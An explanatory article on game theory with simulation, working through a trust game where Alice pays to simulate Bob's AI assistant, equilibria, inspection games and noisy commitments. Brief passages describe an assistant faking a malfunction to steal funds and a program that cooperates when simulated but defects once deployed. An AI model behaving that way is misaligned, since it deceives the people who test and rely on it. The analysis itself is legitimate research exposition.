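# Simulating another player: costly transparency, trust and commitment in two-player games

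## The trust problem and what it means to simulate a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A simulation game is a two-player game in which one player can pay to find out what the other is about to do before deciding how to act. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) developed the theory of these games in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They had computer programs in mind, because anyone who has a program's source code can run a copy and watch what it does before dealing with the original, which nobody can do with a person. Alice is the player who can simulate, and Bob is the player she can simulate. Economists and political scientists had long studied similar situations, such as promises that no court will enforce and commitments that the other side may fail to see. In all of these cases, it is hard to say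 when to believe a promise.

### A promise that Bob would break

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. Bob's company offers her an AI assistant that would manage the money. If Bob instructs the assistant to cooperate, it earns a profit of $50,000, which he and Alice split evenly. He can also instruct it to defect, in which case the assistant fakes a malfunction while siphoning off the whole $150,000. Alice is free to refuse the offer and leave her money where it is. Bob gives his instructions first, Alice cannot see them, and the two deal with each other only once. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff written first, the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues looks like this:

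| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Bob promises to cooperate. If Alice believes him and hands over the money, he gets 25 by keeping his word and 150 by breaking it. If she does not believe him, he gets nothing either way. Keeping the promise therefore never pays him more, and it costs him 125 if she hands over the money. Alice can work this out too, so she expects to lose 100 if she trusts him, and she walks out. The $50,000 profit arises in both cells of the top row, and theft only changes who gets it. Walking out protects Alice's savings, but it also means the profit is never made.

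Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. Of the four cells, only walking out with defection qualifies. Alice would lose by trusting, and Bob gains nothing by switching to cooperation when Alice has already left. Trust with cooperation is not an equilibrium because Bob gains 125 by defecting. Trust with defection is not one because Alice saves 100 by walking out, and walking out with cooperation is not one because Alice gains 25 by trusting.

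Bob might also use a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with fixed probabilities. If he defects with probability q, trusting him is worth 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q to Alice on average, which is zero at q = 20%. The game therefore has a range of equilibria in which Alice walks out and Bob would have defected at least 20% of the time. Both players get zero in all of them. Alice does not need certainty to trust Bob, since she would still gain on average if he defected 10% of the time. But if Bob knew that she was going to trust him, he would defect more often than that.

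Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a trust game with slightly different numbers, in which Bob does strictly better by defecting even if Alice stays out. Sharing the returns is therefore worse for Bob whatever Alice does, so Alice can rule it out. She then has no reason to invest, because investing made sense only if Bob might share. They also gave this game and three other social dilemmas to six recent language models. In single games with nothing added to support cooperation, all six defected throughout, so the argument describes the behaviour of real AI systems reasonably well. Tewolde and colleagues also tested some known remedies: repeated play, reputations, mediators who choose on the players' behalf, and contracts that move payments between them. Simulation is another remedy, and it requires neither a third party nor any future dealings between Alice and Bob.

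### What Bob would gain by binding himself

Repeating the promise does not help, because words do not change the payoffs in the table. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk.

Suppose instead that Bob chooses his action first, in front of Alice, and cannot change it afterwards. This is a commitment, and it makes Bob the leader and Alice the follower. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. If Bob commits to defecting, Alice walks out and both get zero. If he commits to cooperating, she trusts him and both get $25,000. He therefore commits to cooperating, which leaves each of them $25,000 better off than in the base game, meaning the game before simulation is added.

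An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* helps explain why Bob profits from losing an option. Two poachers plan to catch a rare antelope. The first must drive the animal towards the second, who will shoot it and load it onto a truck, and could then drive off with it. The first poacher therefore fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. The second should welcome the alarm, because without it the first would not agree to the hunt and there would be no antelope to share.

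In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) states that the leader must be unable to go back on a commitment and that the follower must see it before moving. He illustrates the gain from commitment with a small game in which one action pays the leader one unit more than the other, whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader takes the better-paying action and each player gets 1. If the leader commits to the worse-paying action, the follower responds differently, and the leader gets 2 while the follower still gets 1. Merely announcing the worse-paying action would achieve nothing, because the leader would later back out to collect the extra unit and the follower would expect this.

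In Conitzer's game, only the leader benefits. In the trust game, the follower benefits too, so Alice has her own reason to want Bob to keep his promise and might even be willing to pay for it.

### Paying to look

Bob has no alarm to fit in this story, but he can share part of the assistant's source code. Alice can then pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and find out whether it will cooperate or defect.

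The simulation game is the base game with one extra action for Alice. If she takes it, she pays the simulation cost c, learns which action b Bob has chosen, and responds as well as she can. Her payoff is

max over a of u_A(a, b) − c,

where a runs over her ordinary actions and u_A is her payoff in the base game. Bob receives whatever b earns him against that response. In the trust game the sensible response is obvious. Alice trusts a Bob who cooperates, which gives her 25 − c and him 25, and she walks out on a Bob who defects, which gives her −c and him nothing. With the programmer's fee at 7, she ends up with 18 or with −7. The loss of 100 is no longer possible for an Alice who simulates. Nor would she ever pay more than 25 for the service, since 25 is the most she can earn and she can have zero for free.

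If Alice simulates, Bob's incentives also reverse, because cooperating earns him 25 and defecting earns him nothing. If she relies on him without simulating first (blind trust), defecting still earns him 150. Since he cannot tell which she is doing, his choice depends on how likely each is, and the resulting equilibrium involves some simulating, some blind trust and some defecting.

Kovařík and colleagues' results depend quite heavily on several assumptions. One is that the simulation is accurate. Alice learns the exact action Bob will take, and if his program tosses a coin, she learns how it will land. To be accurate, the simulation must also run the same program she later deals with. If Bob handed over fake code, or changed the code after sharing it, the programmer's report would describe a different program.

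Kovařík and colleagues also assume that Bob's program cannot tell whether Alice is simulating it, or at least cannot act on that knowledge. Otherwise, Bob could write a program that cooperates when simulated and defects once it has the money, making the test worthless. They expect this condition to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable, and it is probably the most fragile part of the construction.

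Kovařík and colleagues also assume that Alice makes no threats she would not carry out. Once she knows what Bob has chosen, she does whatever is best for her. Suppose Bob could choose how to divide the profit. Alice might want to announce that she will simulate him and walk out if he offers her less than four fifths. But if the simulation shows that he offers half, she has already paid the fee and can still get 25 by accepting. Bob knows she will accept, so the announcement has no effect. The assumption matters little in the plain trust game, because nobody would expect Alice to walk out on a cooperative Bob. It is more restrictive in games with more room for bargaining, and they acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply.

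Finally, only Alice can simulate, and neither player can change c.

### Commitment, signal and transparency

People who discuss trust often use "commitment", "signal" and "transparency" as if they were near enough the same thing. For simulation the differences matter.

A commitment restricts what Bob can do later, or what he will want to do. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with applying this idea to 1950s foreign policy: states can make their commitments more credible by making it impossible or too costly to go back on them. In the trust game, a penalty of more than 125 for defecting makes Bob's commitment credible. With a penalty of 130, he would get 20 from defecting and 25 from cooperating, so he would keep his word even if his character stayed the same.

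A signal is a visible act that changes what Alice believes about Bob. Suppose Bob spends 20 on an impressive office before Alice decides. He then ends up with 130 if he defects and 5 if he cooperates. The gap is still 125, so he still wants to defect. The spending can inform Alice only if Bob has a lasting trait hidden from her, such as being trustworthy, which game theorists call his type. The spending must also be worthwhile for one type and not for another. The trust game as it stands has only one type of Bob, and Alice knows his payoffs exactly, so she would learn nothing from the office.

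Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, made this distinction for political leaders. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer a cost later if they do not follow through, or sink costs, by incurring them up front, as when they mobilise troops. The terminology is a little unfortunate, since Fearon counts both as costly signals. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats hand-tying as commitment and sunk costs as signalling, and notes that international relations scholars often confused the two before Fearon's paper.

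Martin's own model includes both commitment and signalling in a situation much like the trust game. One state decides whether to join an international institution, and a second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first, at the risk that the new member will cheat. The institution's penalty for cheating works as a commitment, and a large enough penalty keeps even an unreliable member honest. If the penalty restrains only reliable members, an entry fee can serve as a signal of reliability. A moderate fee is worth paying for a state that intends to cooperate, but not for one that intends to cheat and take the penalty. If the fee is too low, states that intend to cheat also pay it, and if it is too high, no state joins.

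Transparency lets another player see a choice, but by itself it doesn't change Bob's options or payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally for programs that play on behalf of the players. For every program that Bob might submit, a rule specifies what Alice's program believes about it. Under full transparency, Alice's program is certain which program Bob submitted. With no transparency, its belief is the same whatever Bob submits, and the players are back in the base game. Most practical cases lie in between, such as when outsiders can question a program but cannot look inside it.

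A commitment is of little use if nobody can see it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, an example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Soviet Union builds a machine that automatically retaliates against any nuclear attack but keeps it secret, so the certain retaliation deters no one. Transparency without commitment also fails, because if Bob can rewrite his instructions after Alice has read them, she has spent resources to learn a plan that he may no longer follow.

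Simulation makes Bob's action transparent to Alice, who gives up some of her payoff to see it. It doesn't commit Bob any further, because he already fixed his action when he instructed the assistant. In the base game this commitment did him no good because Alice couldn't see the instruction, which put him in rather the same position as the owners of the secret machine. When Alice simulates, she sees an action that Bob can no longer change, so both of Conitzer's requirements for a leader are met. Simulation doesn't signal Bob's type, since Alice learns only one action in one game, and a Bob who cooperates here may be no more trustworthy than before.

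Bob's choice thus acts as a commitment, but only if Alice pays to see it. If a subsidy pushed c below zero, she would always simulate, and the game would become the one with Bob as leader, where each of them gets 25. When c is positive, Alice is like a follower who must pay to see the leader's commitment, a comparison that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) make in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Bob, unlike an ordinary leader, has to instruct his assistant without knowing whether the follower is watching, because Alice decides how often to look.

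## How paying to simulate makes cooperation stable

Suppose that Alice simulates every time. Bob then does best by cooperating, so he earns 25, and she keeps 18 after paying the programmer (in thousands of dollars, as before). This isn't an equilibrium, because if Bob is certain to cooperate, Alice learns nothing from the programmer's report and could keep 25 by not buying it. But once she stops simulating, Bob gains 125 by defecting. If he is certain to defect, she would be paying 7 to confirm what she already expects, so she walks out. The process stops there, with both of them back where they were before Bob shared the code.

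Cooperation can last only if Bob is unpredictable enough that simulating him is worth the fee to Alice, and Alice simulates him often enough that he doesn't expect to gain by cheating.

### Solving the trust game

With a fee of 7, the simulation game adds one row to the table:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
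| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise they would drop the worse one. Bob must therefore defect at a rate that leaves Alice indifferent between simulating him and trusting him blindly, and Alice must simulate at a rate that leaves Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Let q be the probability that Bob defects. Blind trust gives Alice 25(1 − q) − 100q on average. Simulating gives her 25(1 − q) − 7, since she pays the fee whatever she finds. The two are equal when

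100q = 7, so q = 7/100.

Simulating costs Alice 7 each time and saves her 100 whenever Bob defects, so she breaks even when he defects 7% of the time.

Now let p be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose that she trusts blindly the rest of the time. Cooperating gives Bob 25 in either case, since she ends up trusting him with or without a report. Defecting gives him 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. He is indifferent when

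150(1 − p) = 25, so p = 5/6.

Alice therefore simulates five times in six and trusts Bob without simulating one time in six. Her average payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bob's is 25. She has no reason to walk out, since that would give her zero. Kovařík and colleagues report the same numbers. Both players do better than in the base game, where each gets zero.

If 600 separate pairs play this way, on average 558 of the Bobs cooperate and 42 defect. The Alices catch 35 of the defectors and lose their savings to the other seven. Together the Alices collect 13,950 in profits, lose 700 to theft and pay programmers 3,500 in fees, which leaves 9,750, or 16.25 each. They would have 5,250 more if every Bob cooperated and no Alice checked, and the fees account for two thirds of that difference.

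Bob's promise to cooperate is still not fully reliable, but Alice only needs him to defect less than 20% of the time. Nothing in the base game kept his defection rate that low. When Alice simulates him five times in six, he gains nothing on average by defecting more than 7% of the time.

### Why a cheaper fee does not mean more simulation

For a general fee c, the same steps give q = c/100 and leave p at 5/6. Alice's payoff becomes 25 − 1.25c. The table shows a few values, with all payoffs in thousands of dollars.

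| Fee c | Bob defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 5/6 | 1.25 | 25 |

Lowering the simulation fee makes Bob defect less often but does not change how often Alice simulates. Suppose the fee drops from 7 to 1 while Bob still defects 7% of the time. Simulating is now better for Alice than blind trust, so she wants to do it every time. But if she does, Bob stops defecting, and then she has no reason to pay even 1. They reach equilibrium again only when Bob defects 1% of the time, which makes Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting him at the new fee. She must still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and his payoffs of 25 and 150 have not changed.

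Bob's payoff stays constant for a related reason. He is indifferent between his two actions, so his average payoff equals what he gets from cooperating, which is 25 at any fee for which Alice never walks out. He benefits greatly if the fee falls below 20 but, within this model, gains nothing if it then falls from 19 to 1. Alice gets the whole benefit of that further reduction. She gains 1.25 for each unit off the fee, with 5/6 of a unit coming from smaller payments to the programmer and the rest from Bob defecting less often.

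Alice's payoff declines smoothly as c rises and reaches zero at c = 20. Above that, the equilibrium disappears and Bob's payoff drops straight from 25 to zero.

### Evidence from inspection games

Social scientists know the same reasoning from the inspection game, a model of crime and policing. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), a citizen gains g from a crime and suffers a penalty p if an inspector is looking. The inspector pays k to inspect and earns r for catching an offender. In equilibrium, citizens offend with probability k/r, and inspectors inspect with probability g/p.

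Without the option of walking out, the trust game has this form. Bob gets 125 more from stealing than from cooperating when Alice doesn't simulate him, but if she does, he misses out on the 150 he would have stolen. Alice pays 7 to simulate and saves 100 by catching a defector. So k/r = 7/100 and g/p = 125/150 = 5/6, as before.

In the inspection game, heavier penalties reduce inspection rather than crime, because inspectors can then deter citizens with fewer checks. Similarly, if theft in the trust game were worth 300 to Bob and Alice's possible losses stayed the same, he would still defect 7% of the time, but she would have to simulate eleven times in twelve.

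People behave only partly like this. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play 30 rounds of an inspection game in a laboratory. Citizens could steal from one another, and inspectors could pay to check on them. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, the heavier penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell, but by less than that, and thefts fell too.

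Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, varied the inspectors' incentives in an experiment with 200 participants. This is closer to changing Alice's fee. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced crime, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which it does not predict. If people in Alice's position respond to a lower fee in the same way, they will simulate more than five times in six, and Bob's best reply is never to defect. This mistake would therefore help cooperation, at least until the people in Alice's position noticed that they kept paying for simulations that showed no defection.

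It is also unclear whether players who learn from experience would find the equilibrium. Friedrich and Senn (2012), in *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games*, studied a game between an employer, who can pay to inspect, and an employee, who can shirk. In equilibrium, the shirking rate equals the inspection cost and the inspection rate is always one half. They had simulated networks of neurons learn the game by trial and error against each other. With their own learning rule, behaviour oscillated around the equilibrium, and the shirking rates agreed well with those of human players. With temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the networks did not reach the equilibrium.

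*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces the two calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling. In finite ones, chance eventually pushes each population into a single strategy, so the mixture never lasts. Penalties also matter again. Very heavy penalties tend to eliminate crime, as do penalties only slightly above the gain from crime, while moderate ones work worst. The citizens and inspectors cannot walk out, so these results do not carry over directly to the trust game. They are still a reason to read "stable" narrowly here, because a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that populations of Alices and Bobs would reach it or stay there.

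### The value of information

Alice's side of the calculation has a general form. Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information as the amount that Alice would gain, before costs, from knowing Bob's action instead of only its probabilities. If Bob plays each action b with probability π(b), it is

VoI(π) = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u_A(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u_A(a, b).

The left-hand term is her average payoff if she can choose the best response to each of Bob's actions. The right-hand term is her average payoff from the best single response to all of them. Simulating therefore gives her the payoff of her best ordinary action, plus VoI(π), minus c.

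VoI(π) must therefore equal c whenever Alice simulates sometimes but not always. If it were smaller, some ordinary action would be better than simulating, so she would never simulate. If it were larger, simulating would be better than every ordinary action, so she would always simulate.

In the trust game, if Bob defects with probability q, the value of information is 100q as long as q is at most 20%. In that range, Alice's best ordinary action is to trust, and a report saves her 100 whenever Bob is about to defect. Above 20%, her best ordinary action is to walk out, so a report helps only when it shows that Bob will cooperate, and its value is 25(1 − q). The value of a report peaks at 20, when q = 20%, so no simulation equilibrium exists at fees above 20.

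The equality also explains why paid simulation so rarely eliminates cheating. If Alice could already predict Bob's action perfectly, she would not pay any fee to simulate him. For her to keep paying some of the time, Bob has to remain somewhat unpredictable, which in the trust game means defecting now and then. This result depends on Alice seeing the action itself. In the later model of Kovařík and colleagues, she pays to learn only Bob's probabilities. In equilibrium she would already know that he defects 7% of the time, so simulating him would tell her nothing new.

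Alice's gain from simulation is also indirect. If Bob defects 7% of the time, she would earn 16.25 even if she never simulated, so simulating him leaves her no better off after the fee. She benefits because the possibility of being simulated keeps Bob's defection rate at 7%. Since Bob cannot see how often she simulates, she can always do it less often. The situation would be different if she could commit in advance to simulating.

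### Subsidised and prohibitive fees

With a subsidy, Alice always simulates, because she gets the payoff of her best response to whatever Bob does plus the subsidy, which is more than any ordinary action can give her. This makes Bob the leader. In the trust game, Alice gets 25 plus the subsidy.

In the borderline case where the fee is exactly zero, Bob always cooperates in the good equilibria, and Alice may simulate with any probability from 5/6 upwards, since a report she doesn't need costs her nothing. She trusts him whether or not she simulates, so the outcome is certain even when her choice to simulate is random.

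At the other extreme, Kovařík and colleagues prove that Alice never simulates if c exceeds the difference between the highest payoff she could get and the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever Bob does. The equilibria are then those of the base game. In the trust game, this difference is 25 − 0 = 25, which is slightly higher than necessary, because Alice already stops simulating at 20. Suppose the fee is 22. Alice would do better to trust blindly with probability 20% and walk out otherwise, whether Bob cooperates or defects. If he cooperates, she gets 5 on average, compared with 3 from simulating. If he defects, she loses 20 on average, compared with 22 from simulating.

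### From the trust game to other games

Kovařík and colleagues show that much of this holds in any two-player game with finitely many actions. The set of equilibria changes character at only finitely many values of c, called breakpoints. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, every equilibrium lies on a path of equilibria along which Alice's strategy stays the same and Bob's probabilities change linearly with c. The trust game has breakpoints at 0 and 20.

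The proof starts by fixing the actions that each player uses with positive probability, which makes the conditions for equilibrium linear equations and inequalities. Alice's probabilities must keep Bob indifferent between the actions he uses. His payoffs don't depend on the simulation fee c, so her strategy can stay the same as c changes. Bob's probabilities must keep Alice indifferent, and c is subtracted from her payoff when she simulates, so his probabilities change linearly with c. This linear change continues until one of his probabilities reaches zero or an action that Alice was not using becomes attractive. Because there are only finitely many sets of actions, there are only finitely many such stopping points.

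They can say more when simulation is cheap, meaning that c is positive but below the first breakpoint above zero. Suppose also that Bob never cares how Alice chooses between equally good responses. Every equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates then consists of a baseline and a deviation:

- Alice plays her baseline with probability 1 − p and simulates with probability p.
- Bob plays his baseline with probability 1 − αc and his deviation with probability αc, where α is a positive constant.

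In the trust game, the baseline is trust and cooperation, the deviation is defection, and α is 1/100. In general, Alice's baseline must be a best response to Bob's. Bob's baseline must be the best action he could commit to among those that call for the same response from her. His deviation normally pays him more than the baseline if Alice isn't looking and less if she is. (There is also a reversed case, in which he deviates in the hope that she is looking.)

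If Bob has several tempting deviations, he uses the one with the highest ratio of gain to loss:

r = (gain over the baseline if Alice does not simulate) / (loss against the baseline if she does).

To deter that deviation, Alice has to simulate with probability p = r/(1 + r). For defection, r is 125/25 = 5, which gives p = 5/6 again. Suppose Bob could also skim off a smaller sum, which would leave him with 60 and Alice with a loss. The ratio would be 35/25 = 1.4, so a simulation rate of 7/12 would deter skimming. Alice already simulates at a rate of 5/6 to deter defection, so Bob never skims.

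It follows that when the simulation fee is low, every equilibrium of a game with generic payoffs is either pure or has each player mixing between exactly two actions. Generic payoffs are, roughly, payoffs without coincidences. Formally, a statement holds for generic payoffs if it holds with probability one when all the payoffs are drawn at random. Without ties, Alice has a single best response to each of Bob's actions, so the baseline is one pair of actions. Each possible deviation also requires its own simulation rate, and since Alice can have only one rate, Bob can have only one deviation. Alice can't simulate all the time either, because Bob would settle on his single best commitment and she would save the fee by responding to it without simulating.

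The restriction to generic payoffs excludes games with ties, which are common when players move in turn. The trust game is one example, since walking out gives zero whatever Bob has done. Its simulation equilibrium still has the two-action form, but Kovařík and colleagues leave the general treatment of such games to later work.

### When cheap simulation helps both players

The main positive result, Theorem 5 in the full version of the paper, concerns generalised trust games, in which letting Bob commit to an action would leave both players better off than in any Nash equilibrium of the base game. The only obstacle to a better outcome is that Alice cannot rely on Bob. The theorem again assumes that Bob doesn't care how Alice chooses between responses that are equally good for her. For every sufficiently low positive fee, the simulation game then has an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes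 simulates and both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game.

The proof is constructive. Let b be Bob's best commitment and a Alice's response to it.

1. The pair (a, b) is better for both players than any equilibrium of the base game, so it cannot be one itself. Alice is already responding as well as she can, so Bob must have some action d that pays him more against a.
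2. If Alice sees d coming and responds to it, Bob gets less than he would from b, because b is his best commitment. Her response to d must also differ from a, since otherwise d would have been a better commitment than b.
3. Alice can therefore mix a with simulation so as to make Bob indifferent between b and d, and Bob can mix b with d so as to make her indifferent between a and simulation. His probability of playing d is proportional to c. If several deviations tempt him, the one with the highest ratio r goes into the mixture, and the others are then not worth his while.
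4. As c shrinks towards zero, Bob almost always plays b, and both players' payoffs approach those of (a, b). These exceed the payoffs of every base-game equilibrium by a fixed margin, so below some fee the new equilibrium does too.

The full proof also has to cover games in which Bob has several equally good commitments. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version of the trust game with two incompatible ways to cooperate. Alice and Bob earn 25 each if she trusts him in the way that matches his choice, and both lose 999 if she gets it wrong. If Bob chooses between the two at random, Alice always simulates him to learn which kind of trust to offer, and because she always simulates, he never defects. Her uncertainty about how he will cooperate gives her enough reason to pay for the simulation, so he doesn't need to defect some of the time to give her one.

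How low the fee must be to count as "sufficiently low" depends on how much Bob's best commitment leaves for Alice. Suppose that in the original trust game Bob can also run the assistant honestly but keep 45 of the 50 in profit. If Alice sees this, she will still accept, since 5 is better than nothing. Keeping 45 pays Bob more than an even split whether she simulates or trusts blindly, so it becomes the baseline. He still steals everything with probability c/100, but Alice's payoff is now 5 − 1.05c, which turns negative at a fee of about 4.8. The programmer's fee of 7, which was worth paying in the original game, is now too high, and cooperation collapses. Theorem 5 still holds in this game, but Bob's larger share has cut the range of workable fees by three quarters.

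This guarantee does not hold outside generalised trust games. Simulation can hurt one player or both, and determining whether it will help is computationally hard in general.

### The bad equilibrium survives

The option to simulate adds the equilibrium in Theorem 5 without removing any. At a fee of 7, it is still an equilibrium for Bob to defect and for Alice to walk out without simulating. If she is sure that he will defect, simulating would cost her 7 and change nothing, and as long as she doesn't simulate, Bob's incentives are those of the base game. Kovařík and colleagues list both this bad equilibrium and the good one for every positive fee below 20.

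An equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when the fee c is at least as large as the value of information against Bob's strategy in it, because Alice gains from simulating only if that value exceeds c. When Bob plays a single action for certain, the value of information is zero, so every pure equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium at any fee of zero or more.

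Mixed equilibria can disappear when the simulation cost c is low. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two equally good cafés and get 1 each if they do. One equilibrium is for both to choose at random, in which case they meet half of the time. Knowing Bob's choice would raise Alice's payoff from 1/2 to 1, so this equilibrium survives only if c is at least 1/2. The equilibria in which both reliably go to the same café survive at any c. As c rises from zero, the missing equilibria of the base game return one by one and the equilibria with simulation disappear, until only those of the base game are left.

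In the trust game, lowering the simulation fee makes the bad outcome easier to escape but doesn't eliminate it. Alice does better by simulating than by walking out if she thinks the probability that Bob will cooperate is above c/25, where c is the fee. That threshold is 28% at a fee of 7 and 4% at a fee of 1. Without simulation, she would need to put the probability above 80% before dealing with him at all. So a fairly pessimistic Alice might still pay to simulate, and if Bob expects her to do that rather than trust him blindly, he has every reason to cooperate. But if both are convinced that the other has given up, neither has any reason to test this at any positive fee.

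A subsidy eliminates the bad equilibrium because Alice then simulates no matter what she believes about Bob. Kovařík and colleagues treat the fee as given and do not ask who might pay the subsidy, but Bob is an obvious candidate. Suppose he binds himself to pay the programmer's fee of 7, plus 1 to Alice, whenever she simulates. She always simulates, he cooperates, and he ends up with 25 − 8 = 17, compared with 25 in the good equilibrium and 0 in the bad one. The offer is worth making if he thinks the chance of reaching the good equilibrium without it is below 17/25, or 68%.

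## Commitments that are costly or difficult to observe

Bob might want to subsidise Alice's fee because even a small charge gives her a reason not to look. Economists met this difficulty in the 1990s, in work on markets where one firm moves first. In the standard account, which goes back to von Stackelberg, the first firm gains by committing to a large output because the second firm sees this and produces less. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second firm sees eliminates the first firm's advantage.

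### Bagwell's example

Bob's firm chooses a high or a medium output, and Alice's firm then chooses a low or a medium one. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives these payoffs for Bagwell's example (Alice's first, as before):

| | Bob produces high | Bob produces medium |
|---|---|---|
| Alice produces low | 2, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Alice produces medium | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Bob's payoff is one higher from medium output than from high output, whatever Alice does. Alice prefers low output if Bob's is high and medium output if his is medium. If she cannot see his choice, both produce medium and each gets 4. If she sees it perfectly, he commits to high output, she responds with low, and he gets 5 while she gets 2. Unlike in the trust game, Bob's commitment leaves Alice worse off.

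Now suppose that Alice receives a report of Bob's output that is wrong with probability ε, say 1%. If she is certain that he chose high, she will treat any report of medium output as an error and still produce low. Bob's choice then has no effect on hers, so he switches to medium and gets 6 instead of 5. Bob therefore cannot choose high in a pure equilibrium, where neither player randomizes. The only pure equilibrium is for both to produce medium, as they would if Alice saw no report. This holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

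Bob would lose little from the errors if Alice believed every report. He would get 5 − 2ε on average from high output and 4 + 2ε from medium, so he would choose high as long as fewer than a quarter of the reports were wrong. His commitment fails because Alice ignores the reports when she is already sure what he will do.

### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell's conclusion applies only to pure equilibria, and van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that nobody had justified leaving out the mixed ones. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In the example above, it looks like this:

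- Bob produces high with probability 1 − ε and medium with probability ε.
- After a report of high output, Alice produces low.
- After a report of medium output, she produces low with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) and medium otherwise.

A report of medium output now has two equally likely explanations. Either Bob chose high and the report is wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)ε, or he chose medium and the report is right, which has probability ε(1 − ε). Because Bob sometimes does choose medium, Alice has a reason to take the report seriously. Low and medium output both give her 2.5, so she is willing to mix between them. She acts on such a report about half of the time, which lowers Bob's payoff just enough to cancel the extra unit he would get from medium output. For 1% noise, *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), a paper on software for solving games, gives payoffs of 489/98 (about 4.99) for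 Bob and 2.01 for Alice.

This also works in the trust game. Suppose simulation were free but the programmer's report were wrong 1% of the time. In the corresponding equilibrium, Bob defects about one time in 400. Alice trusts him after a good report, and still trusts him 16% of the time after a bad one. On average, she gets $24,700 and he gets $24,800, compared with $25,000 each if the report were perfect.

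Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the positive result to games with many leaders and followers. They considered subgame perfect outcomes, in which players would respond optimally even to unexpected moves. In generic games, small noise leaves at least one such outcome of the noiseless game approximately intact, though not necessarily every one.

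Players would not necessarily end up in the favourable equilibrium. At 1% noise, Bagwell's example has three equilibria: the one just described, one in which both produce medium, and one in which Bob produces high only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria selects the one that favours Bob.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, replaced rational players with populations that learn or imitate, and mostly found the opposite. The equilibrium in which both produce medium has an advantage because each player would strictly lose by leaving it, whereas in the mixed equilibrium both are indifferent. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which more successful strategies spread, populations that start close enough to the medium outcome move towards it, and the range of such starting points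 does not vanish as the noise shrinks. Populations near the mixed equilibrium circle around it without settling. In finite populations with more than 1/ε members (more than 100 at 1% noise), rare random changes of strategy eventually lead to the medium outcome almost all of the time. Only one process uniquely selected Bob's preferred outcome. It assumes infinite populations whose members keep switching to the best response to current play, and Oechssler and Schlag consider it somewhat unrealistic.

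### Noisy commitments in the laboratory

People do better than these models of learning suggest. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 142 people play a game much like Bagwell's for small sums of money. Leaders earned 4.80 German marks if they chose high output and the follower gave way, and 3.20 if both chose medium. As in Bagwell's version, medium output paid the leader a fixed amount more than high output, here 1.60 marks, whatever the follower did.

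In the noisy sessions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside of the envelope. The follower responded to the choice written on the outside before opening the envelope. Nobody met the same opponent twice, and sessions lasted five rounds, except for one extra session of ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders committed to high output.

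| Error rate | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

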